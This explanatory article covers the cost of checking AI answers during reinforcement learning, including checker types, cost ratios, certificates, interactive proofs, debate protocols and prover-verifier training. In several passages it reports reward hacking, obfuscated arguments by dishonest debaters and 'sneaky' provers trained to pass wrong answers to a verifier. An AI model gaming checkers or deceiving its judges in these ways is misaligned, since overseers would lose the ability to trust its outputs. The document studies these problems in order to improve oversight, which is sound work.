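# When Checking an AI's Answer Costs More Than Producing It

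## What is being compared when checking is said to cost more than producing?

Reinforcement learning is a method of training an AI model on its own attempts at a task. The model makes an attempt, something scores it, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use the method to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, and they are extending it to science and medicine. Scoring takes well under a millisecond of processor time for a move in a Sudoku puzzle, half an hour on a reserved graphics processor (GPU) for the speed of a program, and years for the effects of a diet. Producing an attempt also takes resources. Whether producing or scoring takes more affects what a model can practise on at scale, but the comparison means little until it is clear what each side includes.

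### The training loop

A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning the model writes and any tools it uses. In each training step, the model produces several rollouts for each task in a batch. A checker, also called a verifier, gives each rollout a reward, which the training algorithm uses to update the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes training DeepSeek-R1-Zero this way, with 32 questions per step, 16 rollouts per question and 10,400 steps. That required 512 checks per step and about 5.3 million over the run, so even a little time or money spent on each one adds up.

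In an older form of the method, the reward came from a reward model, a neural network that developers train to predict which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler arrangement, in which a fixed function gives a set reward if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The training data were roughly 30,000 prompts whose answers a program could check, either by comparing a mathematical answer with a known one or by testing whether a response met a stated constraint.

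The algorithm that turns rewards into an update matters here because it decides how many rollouts need a verdict. A common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an attempt should be expected to go. GRPO drops that network and compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If r is a rollout's reward, its advantage is

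A = (r − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and the standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one gets about −0.58. If two of the four were right, the advantages would be +1 and −1. So the lone success on a hard problem is reinforced more strongly than either success on a problem of medium difficulty. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to questions on which the rewards vary little.

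When the verdicts do not vary, the weight drops to zero. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, each score equals the group's mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from rollouts that have already been generated and checked. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

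### Checkers, and how they err

Ordered roughly by price, from cheap to dear, the usual checkers are these:

1. Answer matching. A program extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. A related string comparison gives an idea of the price: in *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), scoring responses by their overlap with a reference text added 0.67% to the time of a training step, compared with handing out random rewards.
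2. Unit tests. A computer runs the program that the model has written on prepared inputs and looks at the outputs. *Code-A1* (2026) cuts each run off after 10 seconds so that slow programs do not hold up training.
3. A proof assistant or program verifier, which checks mechanically that each step of a formal argument follows. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) allows 30 seconds per check for programs in the language Dafny and 90 seconds for Nagini, a verifier for Python.
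4. A learned checker, meaning a model that developers have trained or prompted to judge answers. A reward model added 8.28% to step time in the comparison that put text overlap at 0.67%. Among the studies that Gupta and Joshi collect, one consulted a small model only when a rule had rejected an answer and paid 6% in extra step time. Another put a model behind its rules and paid 25.7% in extra training time.
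5. An experiment. *CUDA-L1* (2025) trained a model to write faster GPU programs and measured each candidate for 30 minutes on a GPU that did nothing else meanwhile.
6. An expert, who reads the answer and charges by the hour.

The order is typical but has exceptions. A small reward model can score a short answer in less time than a program verifier takes to start up, and some experiments are quick. Checks that use more resources are also not always more accurate.

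A checker's false positive rate is the share of wrong answers it accepts, and its false negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. Subtracting both from 1 gives Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. On MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey found that a rule-based matcher rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model cost more and did much worse, accepting 33.6% of wrong answers and rejecting 16.2% of right ones, for a J of about 0.50.

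In the four-rollout example, if the checker wrongly accepts the second rollout, the rewards become 1, 1, 0, 0. The bad answer's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1 and the good answer's falls from +1.73 to +1, so the update reinforces both equally. If the checker instead rejects the one right answer, all four rewards are zero and the group provides no learning signal. When the checker reliably accepts some kind of wrong answer, training can drift towards producing it. This is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to get the checker's approval without doing the task.

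What counts as an error also depends on what the developer wanted. A check against an answer key will pass a correct number that the model reached through faulty reasoning. Gupta and Joshi point out that this is a true positive if the goal is correct answers and a false positive if the goal is valid reasoning. Answer matching takes so little work partly because it doesn't involve checking the reasoning.

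### The cost ratio and its units

The cost ratio, ρ, is the cost of checking one answer divided by the cost of producing it, both measured in the same unit. When ρ is above 1, most of the money or time spent on an answer goes to checking it.

Checking and producing are hard to measure in the same unit because they often use different resources. A model generates text on GPUs. Tests and proof checkers mostly run on ordinary processors (CPUs), experiments may occupy a laboratory, and experts spend their own time. Any of these checking resources can go into the numerator of ρ, and the choice can determine whether ρ is above or below 1.

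*EfficientRollout* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) timed training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems. Without the paper's speed-ups, the model took 82.4 seconds to generate 1,024 rollouts on 8 GPUs, or 0.64 GPU-seconds per rollout. The worked example here assumes that the rollouts were short programs instead, and that testing each one kept a single CPU core busy for 10 seconds, the limit in *Code-A1*. This combination and the GPU price in the third row are hypothetical, but the figures are realistic in size.

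| What is counted | Producing | Checking | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time per answer | 0.64 s | 0 s | 0 |
| Processor time per answer, CPU and GPU seconds counted alike | 0.64 s | 10 s | about 16 |
| Money per answer, if a GPU costs 50 times as much as a core | 32 core-seconds' worth | 10 core-seconds' worth | 0.3 |
| Elapsed time per batch, tests on 64 cores | 82.4 s | 160 s | 1.9 |
| Elapsed time per batch, tests on 1,024 cores | 82.4 s | 10 s | 0.12 |

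Every row describes the same test of the same program. Someone short of GPUs would count the check as zero because it uses none, while someone with only 64 cores would call it the slowest part of the job. The last two rows differ only in how many checks run at once, which depends on the available hardware and not on how hard the answer is to verify.

In real training systems, too, checking can use processor time that somebody pays for and still add little to the wait. According to the supplement to the *Nature* paper *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the rule-based checks need no GPU memory but tend to be "time-consuming". DeepSeek's engineers therefore ran them while the GPUs were still busy with other rollouts, which hid the delay. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports something similar for a 35-billion-parameter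 model. A training step takes about an hour, with just over half spent on updating the model and about a third on generation. Program verification falls in the remainder and overlaps with generation, and lowering the verifier's time limit does not make a step any shorter.

Parallel work also explains two seemingly inconsistent figures in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026), which trained a model on puzzles and checked individual moves. For Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the checker searches for a good move, which takes an average of 98 milliseconds of CPU time. Each update uses 64 puzzles, so running one search per puzzle in turn would take over 6 seconds. Yet the estimated elapsed time for a whole update, which involves many moves per puzzle, is 1.13 seconds. The Sudoku checker takes 0.065 milliseconds per move and 2.41 milliseconds per update.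 Checking a Sokoban move therefore takes about 1,500 times as much CPU time as checking a Sudoku move, but a person watching the training run would hardly notice either delay.

Overlapping checks with other work does not always hide the time they take. The half-hour timing runs in *CUDA-L1* use the same scarce hardware that generates the answers, and each run needs a GPU to itself because other work on the chip would distort the measurement. These checks therefore take a lot of both GPU time and elapsed time. The time needed for human judgement is even harder to hide. If an expert spent five minutes on each of the 1,024 rollouts in the example, one training step would require 85 hours of reading.

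The denominator of ρ, the effort of producing an answer, also varies. *Dockerless* (2026) trained agents that repair software by exploring a code repository, and its rollouts took 2,308 seconds on average. Evaluating one took between 41 and 180 seconds, depending on the checker. Three minutes is a long time for a check, but ρ in elapsed time stays below 0.08 because the answers take so long to produce. If the same check were applied to a one-line answer to a sum, ρ would be very large.

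That leaves the costs that come before the first check. Somebody has to write the answer key or the tests, or train the learned checker. If this setup costs F and serves N checks, and each check then costs c on top, the full ratio for an answer that costs g to produce is

ρ = (c + F/N) / g

The reward model in *Tulu 3* took 9 hours to train on 8 GPUs, or 72 GPU-hours, while the reinforcement learning run that followed took 520. *Tulu 3* used that model to initialise the second network in PPO and took its rewards from rules, but the figure gives an idea of how much compute it takes to build a learned checker. Spread over 5.3 million verdicts, the number DeepSeek-R1-Zero needed, 72 GPU-hours is about 0.05 GPU-seconds per verdict, a small fraction of Kim and colleagues' 0.64 per rollout. Spread over 10,000 verdicts, it is 26 GPU-seconds per verdict, so setup alone makes ρ about 40.

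Compute is only part of F. For the general-purpose part of its training, where no rule could decide what a good answer was, DeepSeek-AI assembled 66,000 pairs of answers to train one reward model and 106,000 labelled responses to train another. F may also recur, because a learned checker can become outdated as the model in training changes. *DeepSeekMath* tried retraining its reward model as training went on. DeepSeek-AI used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks, partly because of reward hacking and partly because retraining them would take substantial computing resources.

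### Wei's asymmetry of verification

*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, sets out the idea behind much of this discussion, which is that for some tasks, verifying a solution is far easier than finding one. A Sudoku takes a long time to solve but only a moment to check. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Answering some questions means reading hundreds of web pages, but a single search will confirm a proposed answer.

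For other tasks, checking takes about as much work as producing. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again, and following someone else's data-processing script can take as long as writing one. For some tasks, checking is harder. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but it would take years to establish whether it benefits a population.

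Wei's examples mix units, comparing engineers' years with a layperson's minutes, and a sentence with a clinical study. This doesn't matter when the gap is that wide, but it would in a case like the 10-second test.

He also argues that people can widen the gap by doing work in advance. A competition problem is trivial to check with an answer key, and a programming exercise is quick to check once it has good test coverage. In the formula above, this moves work from c to F. An answer key saves work only if it is reused, because whoever writes it must first solve the problem. Training DeepSeek-R1-Zero used each key at least 16 times, since it involved 16 rollouts per question. Preparation does not always reduce the effort of checking to almost nothing. Wei's example is a request to name a Dutch footballer, where a list of famous ones would help but an obscure name would still need looking up.

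From the asymmetry he draws what he calls verifier's law: the ease of training AI to do a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He breaks verifiability into five properties:

1. Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
3. Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
4. The verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
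5. The reward is continuous, so that it can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

Only speed and parallel checking concern the resources a check needs, and neither is the same as ρ. The slowest check in *Dockerless* takes far longer than the few seconds Wei's test allows, yet it uses less than a tenth of the resources of the rollout it judges. Checking the 900-digit sum falls easily within that limit, although its ρ is about 1. A task can therefore be easy to train on even when checking is no easier than producing, as long as both take few resources.

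Despite its name, the law is a conjecture about what developers will manage to train. Wei argues that fast and accurate verdicts allow many updates, each carrying a lot of information, which is plausible and fits how GRPO works. But he doesn't define a scale for ease of training, which it would need in order to be proportional to anything. His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. Benchmarks are a skewed sample, though, because, as Wei says, one that was hard to verify would struggle to become popular. Their record is therefore little evidence of how training goes on tasks where checking is slow or expensive. The law's stronger half, that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify, is also hard to refute, because any task AI fails to solve might not have been solvable. Wei words his forecast as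 a "belief" that AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

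## What makes an answer expensive to check?

A completed Sudoku is quick to check because the grid contains everything the checker needs. Computer scientists describe such cases with the class NP. A yes-or-no question belongs to NP if every "yes" has a certificate, which is extra material that lets a program confirm the answer quickly. "Quickly" here means that both the certificate's length and the checking time grow no faster than some fixed power of the question's length.

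### Claims with and without short certificates

The standard example is satisfiability. A formula lists conditions on variables that can each be true or false, such as "A is true or B is false", and the question is whether some assignment of values meets every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 assignments, and every known method takes exponentially long on the hardest formulas. But an assignment that works is 100 bits long, and a checker can confirm it in one pass through the formula.

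Nobody has proved that the search has to be slow. This is the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions can be checked quickly can also be solved quickly. Most researchers expect the answer to be no. Until someone proves it, how much less work checking takes than searching depends on the best search methods known.

The opposite claim, that no assignment works, has no known short certificate. The same thing happens with many pairs of opposite claims:

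| Claim | Short certificate |
|---|---|
| Some assignment satisfies this formula | The assignment |
| No assignment satisfies it | None known in general |
| Some round trip through these towns is under 1,000 km | The route |
| This round trip is the shortest | None known in general |
| This program fails on some input | The input |
| This program never fails | None in general |

A proof that no solution exists can be far longer than a solution. In 2016, Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek examined whether the whole numbers from 1 to N can be split into two groups so that neither group contains a Pythagorean triple, such as 3, 4 and 5. For N = 7,824 they found a split, which takes less than a kilobyte to write down, at one bit per number. For N = 7,825 no split exists, and their computer-generated proof of that took up 200 terabytes.

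Software testing is lopsided in the same way. Anyone can confirm that a program crashes on the input 17 by rerunning it, but a program that works on 17 may still crash on 18. Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 10^38 possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 10^22 years. Random testing can only put an upper bound on the failure rate. After 1,000 random inputs without a failure, a tester can be about 95% confident that the program fails on less than 0.3% of inputs, but those tests would almost always miss a bug that affects one input in a million.

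To rule out bugs altogether, someone has to write a proof that covers all the inputs at once. There is no general procedure for finding such a proof, and whatever formal system the prover uses, some programs that never fail can't be proved bug-free in that system.

### Three answers that cost more to check than to produce

An essay is accurate only if all its factual claims are. Wei observed that fact-checking can take longer than writing, and also cites Brandolini's law, an adage that refuting nonsense takes ten times the energy of producing it. The gap can be much wider when a language model writes the essay. Suppose a model writes an essay with 30 factual claims in 20 seconds, and a person needs two minutes to look up each claim. Checking the essay takes an hour, so ρ in elapsed time is 180. Spot checks don't help much if a single error matters. If one of the 30 claims is false, checking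 six at random finds it only one time in five.

Some of the effort of checking an answer comes from work the author skipped. An author who looked up each claim could attach the source and the relevant passage, so the reader would not have to search for them. The reader would still have to decide whether the passage supports the claim.

Software takes a lot of work to check because the check has to cover every input. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C. Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported in 2009 that designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while proving that the code meets its specification took about 20, which makes ρ about 9 in human labour. About 9 of the 20 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. Counting only the 11 spent on seL4 itself brings ρ down to 5, and the team expected a similar kernel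 to need about 6 person-years of proof, for a ρ of a little under 3. People wrote the roughly 200,000 lines of proof by hand, and the proof still assumed that the compiler and hardware worked correctly. Once the proof existed, a computer could recheck it without further human work, so nearly all the work went into producing the certificate.

In some quantum experiments, nobody knows of a useful certificate at all. In 2019 a team at Google ran random circuits on a chip with 53 quantum bits. Each run returned a string of 53 zeros and ones, and the chip produced a million strings in about 200 seconds. No single string is right or wrong. A working chip returns some strings more often than others, in a pattern that depends on the circuit. To score the chip, the team used an ordinary computer to calculate how likely each observed string should have been, and combined the results as

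F = 2^53 × (average calculated probability) − 1

A perfect chip would score about 1 and random guessing about 0. The team estimated that calculating the score for the hardest circuits would take millions of years, so it scored simpler circuits and extrapolated.

Estimates like this depend on the algorithms available at the time. Google had estimated that an ordinary supercomputer would need 10,000 years to produce comparable samples. By 2021 Feng Pan, Keyang Chen and Pan Zhang had done it in about 15 hours on 512 GPUs. Scoring the chip relies on the same kind of calculation, so it now takes less computation too.

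### Longer certificates

If checking is expensive, the producer can sometimes do extra work to make it cheaper. The simplest way is to supply a longer certificate. Kaptein (2025), in *A Verifier Hierarchy*, derived a limit on what the extra length can buy. Suppose that with certificates of b₁ bits every possible check takes at least f steps, and that with b₂ bits some check takes only g. Then, up to a constant factor,

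b₂ − b₁ ≥ log₂(f / g)

This is because someone with only the shorter certificate could try every setting of the missing bits and run the fast check, which takes g steps, on each. The total, 2^(b₂ − b₁) × g steps, cannot be less than f, the minimum for checking the shorter certificate. Each extra bit can therefore at best halve the checking time, so cutting it from 1,024 steps to 1 takes at least 10 more bits.

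The theorem gives a minimum length for a certificate but doesn't guarantee that a certificate of that length will help. One of Kaptein's examples is checking whether a string of n characters consists of a single repeated block. With the block's length as a certificate, a checker needs about n steps, while a naive search needs about n². But, as Kaptein notes, a standard algorithm finds the block in little more than n steps without a certificate, so the certificate saves almost no steps. The theorem also applies only to worst cases and to checkers that make no random choices.

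For training costs, a more important limit is that the theorem counts a certificate's length but not the work of finding it. The 100 bits that satisfy a formula are easy to transmit, but finding them may take a huge search. A certificate lowers the numerator of ρ but can raise the denominator by much more. Formal proofs in a language such as Lean are certificates of this kind.

### Interactive proofs

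A checker that makes random choices can often do much less work. Suppose someone claims that C is the product of two matrices A and B, each with 10,000 rows and columns. Multiplying them by the schoolbook method takes 10^12 multiplications. In the 1970s, Rūsiņš Freivalds found that a checker can instead pick a random column r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr, which takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds leave less than one chance in a million of missing the error. Those 20 rounds take about 6 × 10^9 multiplications, so ρ is about 0.006.

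Interactive proofs extend this idea to computations in general. A powerful but untrusted prover claims a result, and a weak verifier asks it random questions that are very likely to expose a false claim. Some of this research covers delegated computation, in which a customer pays someone else to run a program and wants to confirm the result without rerunning it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the prover in these schemes does a manageable amount of work, and the verifier's time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Related methods, which produce short proofs that any computer can check, are already widely used.

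Interactive proofs require an exact mathematical definition of the computation being checked. Whether a contract is well drafted has no such definition, because the answer depends on human judgement. Theorists model such judgement as an oracle, which answers questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The central theorems about interactive proofs don't hold for computations that consult an oracle.

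*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) shows that random checks can be enough when a computation is robust, meaning that its result stays the same when a small share of the oracle's answers (here, human judgements) are wrong. To pass off a false result, a dishonest prover would have to falsify more than that share. If the share is 5%, checking 60 answers at random catches the prover about 95% of the time, whether the computation used a thousand judgements or a million. The prover might also cheat about which questions were part of the computation, so the full protocol makes it commit to its answers in advance with a kind of checksum.

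When the result depends on every answer being right, the verifier must check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest adding redundancy, for example by putting each question to several people and taking the majority answer. This makes the computation robust but requires extra judgements.

### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a different remedy in 2018. Two AI models argue over an answer in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The judge then has to settle only the point they disagree on.

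Debate can greatly reduce the work a human judge has to do. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) analyses a debate about the output of a circuit made of simple logic gates. One debater, Alice, writes down the value of every gate, and the other, Bob, either accepts the list or points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer and the values of that gate and its two inputs. For a circuit of s gates this comes to log₂(s) + 3 bits, or 23 bits for about a million gates. Alice still has to write a million values and Bob has to search them, so machines do most of the checking that a person would otherwise do.

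That analysis gives the debaters unlimited computing power. In a 2023 protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the honest debater can win without much more computation than solving the problem would take, even against an opponent with unlimited power. They call the protocol doubly efficient because the honest debater's work stays manageable and the judge's work is far smaller still. The number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, if a model were being trained to draft contracts, having an expert read every draft in full would be far too expensive, but under the protocol the expert sees only a few sentences per contract. In training, the debaters rely on their own predictions of what a person would say, so only the judge's questions take human time. After training, the developer runs the debate without a judge and trusts the answer unless the second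 model finds a flaw.

In a debate without recursion, the first debater must write out its full argument in steps that a careful person could check. For a large change to a software project, this would mean documenting how and why every piece of the code works. A recursive debate avoids this by expanding only the disputed part. A reviewing model might dispute a function's return value, then one step of the function, then the behaviour of a library which that step calls. The judge then only has to look up which version of the library is installed.

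Recursive debate is vulnerable to the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can break an easy question into many hard subclaims, at least one of which is false. The opponent may know the argument contains an error but be unable to find it, and the judge then can't tell it from a sound argument. Beth Barnes reported in 2020 that such arguments had come up unplanned in experiments.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Alice no longer gains by confusing Bob. Alice still divides the claim into subclaims, but Bob now only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice must then pick an estimate and say whether it is too high or too low. If she has hidden an error so well that even she can't find it, Bob can give her subclaims low probabilities, and she loses because she can't show which of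 those estimates are unreasonable.

This protects the judge from false arguments, but a correct argument can also lose if small changes in the probabilities of its subclaims would overturn its conclusion. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in how it defined stability against such changes. Three researchers found and corrected the error and became co-authors of the revised paper, which appeared in July 2026.

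The same three researchers and Brown-Cohen then simplified the protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers on a subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says 66 of them support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. Bob has about a one in four chance of exposing her by checking a single paper from her list, and ten checks would miss only about 6% of the time. But if Alice says 50 papers support the claim, a single wrong one would make it false, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the new rules, he can object that her argument is too sensitive, and she loses.

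Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, s, chosen so that Bob can catch a false claim with probability at least 1/s. In the example with 66 papers, s is about 4. If the debate goes down d levels of subclaims, the number of rounds needed to catch a lie reliably grows as s^d. With three levels, 99 subclaims per claim and s = 4, the debate needs 64 rounds multiplied by a modest factor for confidence, while checking the full tree would mean examining 970,299 claims. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

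Under both the single-prover result and this one, checking takes little work if the conclusion still holds despite a few mistakes. Contracts don't have that tolerance. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions of dollars. The claim that all 500 clauses of a contract are correct fails if one clause is wrong, so its sensitivity is 500. A critic model can still check the claim by reading every clause, as the 2023 protocol allows. But if each clause depended on 500 further claims, and each of those on 500 more, the critic would have 125 million claims to check.

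Experiments with human judges have given mixed results. Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates between people did not improve the accuracy of judges who had little time. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that judges did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

### Training a model to write for a weaker checker

A developer can also train a model to write solutions that are easier to check, but reinforcement learning that rewards only correct final answers can make them harder to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on grade-school mathematics, rewarding only correctness. Its answers improved, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds to judge each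 solution, became slower and less accurate.

The team, then at OpenAI, added a much smaller model as a verifier and trained the two models in alternation. The verifier learned to predict which solutions were correct. The larger model, called the prover, earned rewards for solutions that the verifier rated highly, provided they were correct when it played a helpful role or wrong when it played a sneaky one. After each round, the team trained a new verifier on a mixture of solutions that included the latest deceptive ones.

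Over several rounds the verifier became harder to fool, and the contractors got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though the training used no human judgements. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as the original model's and more often correct. Training worked when the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power. It became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth. When the two had equal computing power, the verifier stopped getting harder to fool, possibly because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

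The model trained to write readable solutions solved about 60% of the problems, against 80% for the model trained only to be correct. The researchers called this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026), a follow-up that reports these figures, splits the job between two models. A solver learns only to get the right answer, and a translator then rewrites its solution in a form that a small verifier can check. The translator must keep the solver's answer, and during training it loses reward if it makes a wrong answer look convincing.

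On 1,024 test problems, the solver alone got 57.0% right, and the solver with its translator got 56.9%. Kim and Lee's own version of the 2024 method got 22.3%. Some of that gap may exist because the older method gave the model no room to reason before writing its proof, as Kim and Lee acknowledge. They ran no tests with people, so it isn't known whether the translations are easier for a human to check. If they are, the producer has to train a second model and generate a second text for every answer to get that improvement.

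### Written once, checked by every reader

Scientific papers show the same imbalance on a larger scale. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, observes that an author writes a paper once, while everyone who wants to verify it has to put in effort of their own. Suppose a paper takes 300 hours to write and three reviewers spend five hours each checking it. Then ρ, the ratio of checking time to writing time, is 0.05. If AI cuts the writing time to 10 hours, ρ rises to 1.5, although the reviewers' work hasn't changed. If 100 later readers also spend an hour each checking the paper, ρ rises to 11.5.

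Ma argues that the effort of writing a paper also used to act as a rough filter. A plausible paper required expertise and months of labour, so many bad ones were never written. Ma thinks more capable AI may not restore this filter, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using unreliable systems as long as plausible papers are rewarded.

Much of a reviewer's effort goes into checking whether the evidence supports the claims. Ma blames this partly on prose, because authors turn the network of claims, assumptions and evidence in their minds into a narrative, and each reader has to reconstruct the network. He proposes that authors publish it alongside the paper as a "blueprint." A reviewer could then examine one claim with its evidence, or attach an objection to that claim, without working through the entire argument.

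Like a certificate, a blueprint takes the author extra work and saves the checker some. But a blueprint can't be checked as conclusively as a satisfying assignment, which either works or doesn't. An author can hide the weakest step inside one vague entry, and an AI can generate a plausible blueprint as easily as a plausible paper. Ma concedes both points and has built a prototype, but no one has tested whether blueprints save reviewers more time than authors spend writing them.

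Some institutions have begun to limit submissions. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or without peer review, relies on volunteer moderators to screen submissions. It received 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month as a temporary measure while it improves its moderation tools.

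Avasthi (2026), a critic of the rule, accepts that the moderators are under pressure but objects that their spare time now determines how much science enters the record. Even rejected papers count towards the limit. The cap doesn't reduce the work of screening each paper, and because it applies per submitter, it doesn't limit the total number of papers either. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) put the number of new papers in October, the first month under the rule, at about 42,000.

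## How does the price of a check limit a training run?

arXiv's moderators can screen only so many papers a month, however many people write. A developer with a fixed training budget has a similar problem, because the model can't learn from a rollout until a checker has scored it.

### How many rollouts a budget buys

Suppose a training run has a budget B, producing a rollout costs c_g and checking it costs c_v, all in the same unit. The number of scored rollouts is

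N = B / (c_g + c_v) = B / [c_g(1 + ρ)]

The second form follows because ρ is c_v / c_g. The formula leaves out the cost of updating the model, which a developer could add to the denominator as a third term. The table assumes a budget that would produce a million rollouts if checking were free.

| ρ | Scored rollouts | With checks at half the price | With rollouts at half the price |
|---|---|---|---|
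| 0.01 | 990,000 | 995,000 | 1,961,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 667,000 | 667,000 |
| 100 | 9,900 | 19,600 | 9,950 |

The ratio ρ is the cost of checking a rollout divided by the cost of generating it. When ρ is 0.01, a developer can almost ignore the cost of checking, and halving the cost of generation nearly doubles the number of rollouts the same budget covers. When ρ is 1, cutting either cost by the same amount has the same effect. When ρ is 100, halving the cost of generation adds only about 50 rollouts to the original 9,900.

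Training runs exist near both ends of this range. *Ring-lite* (2025), a report on a small reasoning model, describes steps of 512 tasks with 16 responses each, or 8,192 responses. Its system can run about 8,000 programs a second, so running one per response would take about a second. In the theorem-proving experiments in *RLVP* (2026), by contrast, the GPU sat almost idle while a proof checker on the CPU worked through each step.

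Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, apply the same arithmetic to a system that generates candidates, checks them all, keeps those that pass and retrains on them. If each round has a budget B and the average check costs τ, the largest affordable batch is B / (c_g + τ), rounded down. When valid new candidates are rare, the expected number of discoveries per round is about

D = B / (c_g + τ) × r × M

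where M is the probability that a candidate is both valid and new, and r is the probability that the checker accepts such a candidate. If checks cost far more than generation, the batch size is close to B / τ and c_g hardly matters. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the verification-dominated regime. A cheaper generator is almost worthless there, but a better one still helps, because it raises M.

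The cost analysis also covers checkers that become more accurate with more computation. Suppose 1 candidate in 100 is valid and new, 90% are invalid, and the checker accepts 90% of the valid new candidates and 1% of the invalid ones. Out of 10,000 candidates, it accepts 90 new discoveries and 90 errors. Once the easy discoveries have run out and only 1 candidate in 1,000 is valid and new, it accepts 9 discoveries and still about 90 errors. The false positive rate would have to fall from 1% to 0.1% to restore an even split.

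Avestimehr and colleagues assume that this rate falls as w^(−a), where w is the computation spent per check. If a is 1, the tenfold improvement takes ten times the computation. When checking uses most of the available computation, the system can then check only a tenth as many candidates. Each candidate is also a tenth as likely to be a discovery, so discoveries per round fall a hundredfold. The power law is a simplifying assumption, and discoveries would fall less if the checker improved faster with computation.

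### One training step at three prices

In *RollPacker*, Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained models in steps of 128 tasks with 8 rollouts each, so each step required 1,024 checks. Kim and colleagues generated the same number of rollouts at 0.64 GPU-seconds each. The table combines that generation cost with three hypothetical prices per check over a run of 250 steps. As in the earlier example, an hour on a GPU costs as much as 50 hours on a CPU core.

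| Price of one check | ρ in money | Checking per step | Checking per run | Steps for the price of 1,000 GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU-second | 0.03 | 17 CPU-minutes | 71 CPU-hours | 5,300 |
| 200 GPU-seconds | 310 | 57 GPU-hours | 14,200 GPU-hours | 17 |
| 200 GPU-minutes | 18,600 | 3,400 GPU-hours | 853,000 GPU-hours | 0.3 |

Generating all the rollouts for the run takes 46 GPU-hours, which costs less than $100 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. The checks cost about $28,000 at the middle price and $1.7 million at the highest. With a budget of 1,000 GPU-hours, a developer paying the highest price couldn't finish a single training step.

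A training run with a low ρ can still need more GPU time than is available. The average rollout in *Dockerless* takes 2,308 seconds. If each rollout used its own GPU for that long, ρ for the 200-GPU-second check would drop from 310 to 0.09. The checks would still take 57 GPU-hours per step, and the rollouts would take another 656. The ratio shows where savings would help most, but the run needs enough GPU time for both the checks and the rollouts.

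### Slow checks and time limits

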